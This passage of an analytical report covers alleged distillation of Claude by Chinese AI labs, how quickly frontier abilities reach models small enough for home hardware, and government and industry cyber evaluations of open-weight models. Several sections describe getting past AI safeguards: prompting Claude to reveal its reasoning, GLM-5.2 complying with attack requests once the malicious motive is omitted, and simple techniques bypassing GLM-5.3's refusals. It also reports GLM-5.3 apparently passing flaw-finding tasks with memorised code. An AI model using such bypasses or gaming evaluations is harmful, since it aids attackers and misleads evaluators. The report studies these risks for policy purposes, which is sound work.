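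The alleged campaigns often targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. According to Infobae, Alibaba's accounts added a fixed instruction that made Claude reveal its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Exchanges from May to July can't have shaped any Qwen version released before then, so they may not explain the scores of Qwen3.5-9B.

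Anthropic's safeguards may have protected some abilities. According to Infobae, Zhipu first targeted the cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced Fable model, found its defences harder to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

Anthropic says it used internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and information from other firms to identify the three companies in its February post. It has not published enough for outsiders to check these attributions. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on their access to chips, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

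The US government has backed the general accusation. In an April memo, the White House alleged "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China and planned to share information with American AI companies, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory named six companies, and MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

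The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander". By September China was also threatening "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The accused companies have said much less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered Anthropic's first accusation against it in June. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to lead a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

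DeepSeek had addressed part of the question in its paper on R1, where Guo and colleagues write that the pre-training data for the underlying model came only from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training. These statements don't answer the later allegations about Claude.

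American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a US company, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, however, so this differs from using fraudulent accounts to reach a closed one.

### How much the accused companies gained

The number of exchanges indicates how much text a company could have collected, but it doesn't measure how much the company's models improved. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models, which is plenty for teaching a model to reason. Distillation on this scale could supplement pre-training but not replace it. If each exchange contained 2,000 useful tokens (a figure assumed for illustration), the total would be about 300 billion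 tokens, or 2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained the model underlying R1.

Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that distilling at scale still takes advanced chips. This argument supports chip controls against companies building frontier models, but it applies much less to someone who wants a small student model, since the s1 team needed only 16 chips for 26 minutes.

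Much of the disagreement now concerns Kimi K3, a large model that Moonshot announced in July 2026 and released with open weights. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that the model is too good for distillation to have contributed much. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that concerns about distillation are largely overblown because it takes up only a small part of training. But a short phase can matter a great deal, as the 26-minute s1 run showed.

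Other evidence points toward distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but fell well behind on cyber tasks and mathematics. Moonshot may have copied the abilities that were easiest to collect, but concentrating on popular benchmarks could produce the same pattern. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data, which only Moonshot can do.

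## What a single consumer machine can run: the Epoch AI and RAND studies

The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 takes up about 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a good gaming card. In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, an Nvidia gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models of roughly this size that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In 2026 a new RTX 5090 cost $3,800 or more, according to The AI Bench, a buying guide.

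### Which models fit on the card

Epoch AI counted a model only if the card could hold all of it, together with the data it needs while running:

memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

Somala and Emberson assumed that weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit quantization once the scaling factors are included. They allowed 2 GiB for the software that runs the card and 6.6 GiB for an 8,000-token *cache*, which stores intermediate results for each token in the conversation to avoid recomputing them. (A GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB.) By their conversion, the RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB of memory, which leaves 21.2 GiB for weights, or about 42 billion parameters. They set the limit at 40 billion. For the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, the limit was 28 billion.

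The rule counts all of a model's parameters, even if it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a few of them at a time. Some owners get around the limit by keeping part of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower, or by rounding the weights more coarsely, which reduces accuracy. Somala and Emberson expect that allowing for this would modestly shorten the measured lag.

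The limit of 40 billion parameters is also too high for long answers. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and at that length the cache grows to 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, that leaves room for a model of about 25 billion parameters. Many of the strongest models in the study have 30 to 33 billion, so they would fit only with a shorter text or a more compact cache.

### The size of the lag

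The study used four measures. The first two are the science test GPQA Diamond and the academic test MMLU-Pro. The third, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, averages a set of tests that includes both, so it isn't independent of them. The fourth is LM Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

For each measure, Somala and Emberson fitted one line to the record scores of models that fit on a gaming card and another to those of all models. The lag is the average distance in time between the lines. The table also gives scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which fits on the card, and OpenAI's o1, which was at the frontier nearly eight months earlier.

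| Measure | Average lag (months) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 | 71 | 75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 | 81 | 84 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 | 53 | 52 |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 | 1,382 | 1,398 |

The Qwen model does better than o1 on the index and slightly worse on the other three measures. A 16-point gap in LM Arena ratings means that users would prefer o1 about 52 percent of the time, a difference few people would notice.

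The lag was longest on LM Arena, where users ask whatever they like, so developers can't prepare for a fixed set of questions. It was also shrinking there. Small models' ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

### Models tuned to the tests

Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small open models to benchmarks, in which case the lag may be longer in ordinary use than on the benchmarks. One possible case in the study is Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, a point more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, but trailed Claude by 25 points on MMLU-Pro. Tuning could explain this, but so could the model's size, if 4 billion parameters are too few to hold many of the facts that MMLU-Pro tests. The scores may also come from different testers.

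Private benchmarks give better evidence, because developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team behind the private benchmark WeirdML, compared open and closed models on 17 tests. For each test, it set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long it took an open model to pass each one after a closed model first did. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

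The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models pass thresholds early. The comparison covers open models of every size, but there is no obvious reason for small ones to be less tuned to public tests. If the same ratio applied to models on a gaming card, a lag of 7.4 months on public tests would be about 13 months on private ones.

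### Open-weight models of any size

Epoch AI has also measured the lag for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated it at four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Their test was lenient. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring it to have the higher score outright raises the estimate to six months.

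An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has widened slightly if it has changed at all. Both estimates leave out closed models that companies haven't released. The lag may also differ by skill, and for cyber tasks Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months. Interconnects points out that the index tests programming with a very basic setup, while developers train their models to work inside tools such as Claude Code.

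A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. Both scored 51, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

The leading open-weight models are also far too large for a home computer. When Kimi K3 was announced, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 TB, which would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards. The four-month lag therefore applies to companies, universities and anyone who can rent a server, while someone with one card has to wait longer.

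Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the gaming-card study that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The study supports this for general question answering and reasoning, but none of its four measures tests a dangerous skill.

### Laptops in 2026

Results from 2026 broadly agree with the lag of 6 to 12 months. In April, Artificial Analysis published a report on open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. According to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the intelligence index, level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. GPT-5 also has a higher setting, so the small model hadn't necessarily matched GPT-5 at its best.

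A high-end laptop has more memory than a gaming card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a user's article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at 5 tokens per second or faster. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout that period.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
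|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 16 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 47 |

Qwen3.6 27B came second in May 2026 with a score of 46. Its weights need only 15 GB, so it also fits on a gaming card. The scores are for full-precision versions running on servers, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy loses 1 to 3 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits in the laptop only if most of its weights are rounded to about 2 bits, which lowers its score slightly more. Its one-point lead over Qwen could easily disappear, and the extra 100 GB or so of memory added almost nothing to test scores at that time.

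The article also claims that intelligence on a laptop doubles every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. The comparison doesn't make sense, because a test score isn't a quantity like the number of transistors on a chip. A model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. At the claimed rate, the score would reach about 102 by May 2027 on a scale that ends at 100. (The article gives 75, which doesn't follow from its own rate.)

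### Speed, long texts and the number of copies

A home machine that holds a good model is still much less useful than a data centre running the same one. The first limit is speed. To generate a token, the machine has to read all the active weights from memory, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active weights

To generate each token with a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, a machine must read about 40 GB from memory. The top MacBook Pro chip of late 2024 can read 546 GB per second, which allows at most 14 tokens per second, and Hugging Face reports 8 to 12. The larger gpt-oss-120b generates 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same chip because it uses so few of its parameters for each token.

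Reasoning makes slow generation a bigger problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 on the index without reasoning and used 25 million tokens to complete the tests. With reasoning, it scored 42 and used 100 million tokens. A 2026 MacBook Pro can read 614 GB per second from memory, so it can generate at most about 41 tokens per second with a model of this size. Answering one question at a time, it would need at least four weeks to generate 100 million tokens.

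Long texts slow the machine down further and take up memory. On recent MacBook Pros, generation slows by 30 to 50 percent after about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely practical beyond 64,000. This affects agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps, because the files they read and the results of each step add to the text.

The third limit is how many copies can work at once. One set of weights can serve several conversations, but each conversation needs its own cache. By Epoch AI's figures, an RTX 5090 that holds a 27-billion-parameter model has about 14 GiB left, enough for two conversations of 8,000 tokens. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman, whose company sells systems for running models locally, describes about 15 agents running in parallel on eight older gaming cards, which is also roughly two per card.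 He doesn't give their speed or the length of their texts.

Newer designs ease the limit on speed. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, passes each token through the same layers several times, so it has the effective depth of a 48-layer model without storing that many layers of weights. Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor* reports that it matches the newer Qwen3.8 27B on the Artificial Analysis index with a fifth of the active parameters. It writes 38 percent more tokens but needs 2.8 times less computation overall, and uses about the same amount of memory, roughly 20 GB. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, covered in December by Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026), likewise uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

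### From 1 trillion parameters to 30 billion

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has a worrying ability today, and a home machine can hold 30 billion. The model has to become 33 times smaller, which takes about five halvings:

log₂(1,000 / 30) ≈ 5.06

If the parameters needed for a given ability halve every 3.5 months, as in the densing law, this takes about 18 months. At the slower rate of one halving every six months, measured from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, it takes about 30 months.

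Citing the densing law, Osman predicted in mid-2026 that within roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters. He called this prediction conservative.

By one measure, shrinking from GLM-5.2 to 27 billion parameters took about two months. At the rate of the densing law, it should have taken almost 17 months. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the new Qwen model was one point behind both GLM-5.2 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters.

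The calculation failed because it assumed that the large model was no larger than its score required. GLM-5.2 evidently had many more parameters than it needed to score 53 points on this index, just as PaLM had more than it needed to score 60 percent on MMLU. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2 and scored no higher. Extrapolating from an oversized model gives a date that is too late.

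It can also give a date that is much too early. The 3.5-month halving time comes from exam-like tests between 2023 and 2025, and it may not continue or apply to other abilities. For obscure facts, five halvings would take almost six years even at the fastest rate consistent with Bojie Li's measurements.

An equal score doesn't mean that the small model can replace the large one either. Qwen3.6 27B is often said to beat the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has nearly 15 times as many parameters. According to the notes published with Osman's talk, the small model wins some programming tests, but the large one still wins several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The calculation shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rate, but it can't predict when a model with a particular dangerous ability will fit on a laptop.

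### RAND's count of shrinking models

Prateek Puri of RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied the misuse risks of the same trend in *Small models, big threats* (2026). He first took more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The highest average was 52 percent. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

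To find the model size needed to score above 35 percent on a given date, Puri took all the models that had done so by then and used the 25th percentile of their sizes, the size that a quarter of them fall below. He did the same for four other cutoff scores and fitted a curve to each series. Using the percentile rather than the smallest model keeps a single outlier, such as a tiny model trained on the test questions, from setting the trend.

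The drawback is that the percentile depends on which models people upload. Suppose ten models pass the mark, one with 7 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion. The 25th percentile is 70 billion. If users then upload ten slightly modified copies of the small model, 11 of the 20 models have 7 billion parameters, and the "size needed" falls tenfold to 7 billion although nobody has built a better small model. This is a realistic worry because Hugging Face hosts many modified copies of popular models.

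The dates are uncertain too. Puri dated each model by the first upload of its configuration file. If the developer later improved the model under the same name, its better score counts from the earlier date. He checked his dates against the announcements of the well-known Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models and found them consistent, but he didn't estimate the error for the thousands of others. He also acknowledged that many developers may have fitted their models to the tests.

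A tenfold fall each year is close to the 11-fold fall implied by the densing law. This agreement offers only modest support because both studies rely on public benchmarks and open-weight models from the same years. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the year measured also ended well before Puri's preprint of January 2026.

### The computation needed for a harmful campaign

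Puri then estimated how much computing power someone would need to run four kinds of harmful campaign with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based the scale of each on a real case:

| Type of campaign | Real case used for scale |
|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum |
| Phishing | A 2015 fraud against the company Ubiquiti that cost it more than $46 million |
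| Voice cloning | Telephone scams that imitate a relative or friend |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images from photographs of clothed people |

He measured the computation and memory traffic of generating text, images and speech on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. He then ran many simulations with different model sizes, lengths and amounts of material. To cover anything he had missed, he multiplied the upper estimates by ten and divided the lower ones by ten.

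A cluster of ten V100s would exceed every upper estimate, and Puri says such a system costs only thousands of dollars second-hand. A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip, neither of which US export controls covered, could reach much of the estimated range.

A rough check supports the result for disinformation. Puri's simulations covered 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, or 2.5 million to 10 million tokens. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, generating them with models of 2 to 30 billion parameters would take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The upper figure is about 1/125,000 of the compute used to train Phi-3-mini. A V100 can do roughly 15 trillion ordinary operations per second, and even at a tenth of that speed it would finish the largest job in under five days, compared with the two weeks over which the real accounts posted.

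### Why a lower limit would hit ordinary users

Puri argues that if a government lowered its limits on computing power enough to catch campaigns that need so little of it, the limits would affect legitimate users first. He estimated the computation for five ordinary workloads and reports that each needs more than any of the campaigns.

| Workload | Operations, by Puri's estimate |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation system | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |
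| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for 8 hours | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Transcribing 8 hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

The claim is too strong. By the formula above, even the smallest version of the disinformation campaign needs more than the email and call-centre workloads in this table, and the largest version needs about as much as the protein research. Only the recommendation system clearly needs more than the largest version.

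Part of the problem is an arithmetic error. For email screening, Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens, but the correct product is 10 million. Processing that many tokens with the 500-million-parameter model he assumes takes about 10¹⁶ operations, the same as the smallest disinformation campaign.

His conclusion about policy still holds after the correction, because it requires only that legitimate workloads and campaigns overlap in the computation they use, not that every legitimate workload be larger than every campaign. A limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop a laboratory from predicting a few hundred protein structures, and an organisation that screened its email for two weeks would use as much computation as many of the simulated campaigns.

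Limits on computing power could still restrict the size of a campaign. Puri accepts this for threats that grow with computation, such as mass surveillance, but argues that a small campaign can do a lot of harm. His example is the Brexit accounts, which he says are thought to have influenced the vote. But counting posts doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind, and his simulations don't measure influence.

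### Whether small models are good enough

All of these estimates assume that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters is capable enough for the campaigns. Puri concedes that this isn't fully proven. His evidence is good for some campaigns and weak for others.

It is strongest for images and voices, where the relevant models were already small. In one experiment he cites, people identified fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In another, listeners detected about 60 percent of synthetic voice samples, from a dataset that included the output of models with fewer than 10 million parameters. DeepNude used a lightweight model, and more than 95,000 people downloaded it in its first week. Still, it is easier to test whether people recognise a fake voice in a recorded sample than in a live call, where the victim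 can ask questions and the system has to reply within a second or two.

Puri cites a study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that were about as persuasive as those from many larger models. That supports the assumption for single messages. Running thousands of accounts that argue with real people and avoid detection for weeks is harder, and the study didn't test it.

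The evidence on phishing comes from an experiment with Claude 3.5, a closed model whose size Anthropic hasn't published, rather than from a small model. The experiment found its emails as persuasive as those of human experts. To connect this result to small models, Puri notes that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on LM Arena. Epoch AI's figures support this, with 1,382 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 and 1,367 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But LM Arena users vote for the answers they like, and their votes are weak evidence of whether an employee would trust a fraudulent email. Testing phishing emails written by a small model would provide much better evidence.

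The Ubiquiti simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, so the estimate leaves out breaking into them, which may be the hardest part of the fraud. The real attackers took more than $46 million in 2015 without a modern language model, so the difficulty of writing the messages wasn't what stopped other criminals from doing the same.

Crime figures don't yet show how much small models contribute to actual crime. Puri cites $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023 and a security company's report that phishing rose more than 12-fold over the year to September 2023. He adds that reports rarely disclose which models attackers used, so these figures can't be used to distinguish crimes involving small models from those involving large models or no AI.

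Small models have improved a great deal since Puri profiled Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. Qwen3.8 27B, which is still under his limit of 30 billion parameters, currently shares the top position in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. That model can probably write a convincing short message. The assumption is much less certain for campaigns that require specialist knowledge or a long series of correct steps.

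## Cyber and biology tests of open-weight models

Phishing emails and fake social media posts need only fluent text, which small models can already write. Governments worry more about models that could break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. By mid-2026, open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters were only months behind the best closed models at attacking computers. There is much less evidence about models small enough to run on a home computer. In biology, it isn't clear how much practical help even the best models give.

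### A lag of 4 to 7 months

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

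GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI adds that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to the closed models at all four difficulty levels, but the result at the top level is uncertain because it included only eight tasks.

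The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The best closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

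On this test, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier of cyber ability even then. V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months, which is outside the range in AISI's headline.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

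The study also can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026. That month AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview and found gains of a size it had rarely seen. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could find software flaws and build working attacks by itself.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so more attempts could help, but only if the model's failures are partly due to chance.

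### The hardware behind these results

Both models are large. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's roughly 750 billion parameters take up 375 GB, which would require the memory of 12 RTX 5090 gaming cards. The version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters would take up 850 GB and require 27 cards.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on rented data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least six H200s. These models are too large for home computers, but anyone with a modest budget and a cloud account, including a criminal group or a small company, could rent a server like that by the hour.

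### Equal exam scores, unequal attacks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability level with Opus 4.6, in agreement with AISI. It also shows how little a general test reveals about this ability:

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
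| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, or *exploit*, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond but scored little more than a third as high on ExploitBench.

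The same caution applies to small models. Qwen3.8 27B nearly ties with GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, but it may not be able to get as far into AISI's simulated network.

Some security companies rated GLM-5.2 higher than CAISI did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models. But the two companies tested whether it could investigate incidents and discover flaws, which is different from building an exploit or completing an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage attacks in its test. It often got through the early stages but then failed to build on them.

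The much larger Kimi K3 did better. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July. It scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten runs.

### More training, same size

Z.ai then improved GLM-5.2's cyber skills without building a bigger model. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as GLM-5.2 with further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws.

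Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 browser flaws. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's exploit benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none.

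Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Anthropic's results cover one kind of attack. Other evaluators still found a clear lag. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives a longer estimate. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the two sets of attacks weren't identical.

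Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the model's successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised a published flaw can still help an attacker whose target hasn't installed the fix, but it is much less useful for finding a flaw that nobody knows about.

Still, the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that small models' size will keep them from gaining cyber skills. If further training alone produced the improvement, GLM-5.2 wasn't held back by too few parameters. The same kind of training might work on a model with 30 billion parameters, although a result at 750 billion doesn't show that it would.

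Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated network with much stronger protections in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

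### Refusals depend on who runs the model

In a 2026 evaluation, SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, concluded that GLM-5.2 is much closer to the frontier in ability than in safety. The Next Web reported the finding in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a victim. Someone can therefore get help with an attack by leaving out the motive. AISI also had little trouble with refusals.

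In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. All of these figures are for models as their developers released them, before anyone has trained them to stop refusing.

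Closed models depend heavily on safeguards outside the weights. *CyberDualEval* (2026) recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models, and in 99.5 percent of them the company's filters blocked the request or passed it to another model. Five of the seven closed models completed none of the risky tasks, while three open-weight models completed 59 to 64 percent.

The usual comparisons of capability leave out the filters on closed models. CAISI and AISI often test closed models with these filters off because they want to measure the most a model can do. A criminal who can't get past the filters may already get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model.

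### Small models and the Mythos flaws

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the security company AISLE gave smaller, cheaper models the relevant code from flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. All eight models it tried detected the most prominent flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion of them for each token and fits on a gaming graphics card.

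This is the best-known evidence that small models can do what Mythos Preview did, but AISLE had already picked out the flawed code for them. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a large body of mostly harmless code.

False alarms make finding a flaw in a large program much harder than recognising one in a short snippet. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (separate blocks of code), one of which contains a serious flaw, and a model always flags that function but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. Someone using the model would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the real flaw. An error rate that seems low on short snippets can easily produce too many false alarms to check across a whole operating system.

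AISLE responds that the software around the model matters more than the model. A program can divide the code into pieces, run a cheap model over all of them, and test each suspected flaw automatically. This is a fair point, because false alarms are a small problem if a program can dismiss them. But someone has to build that system, and showing eight models the relevant code doesn't prove that the system would work with a small model.

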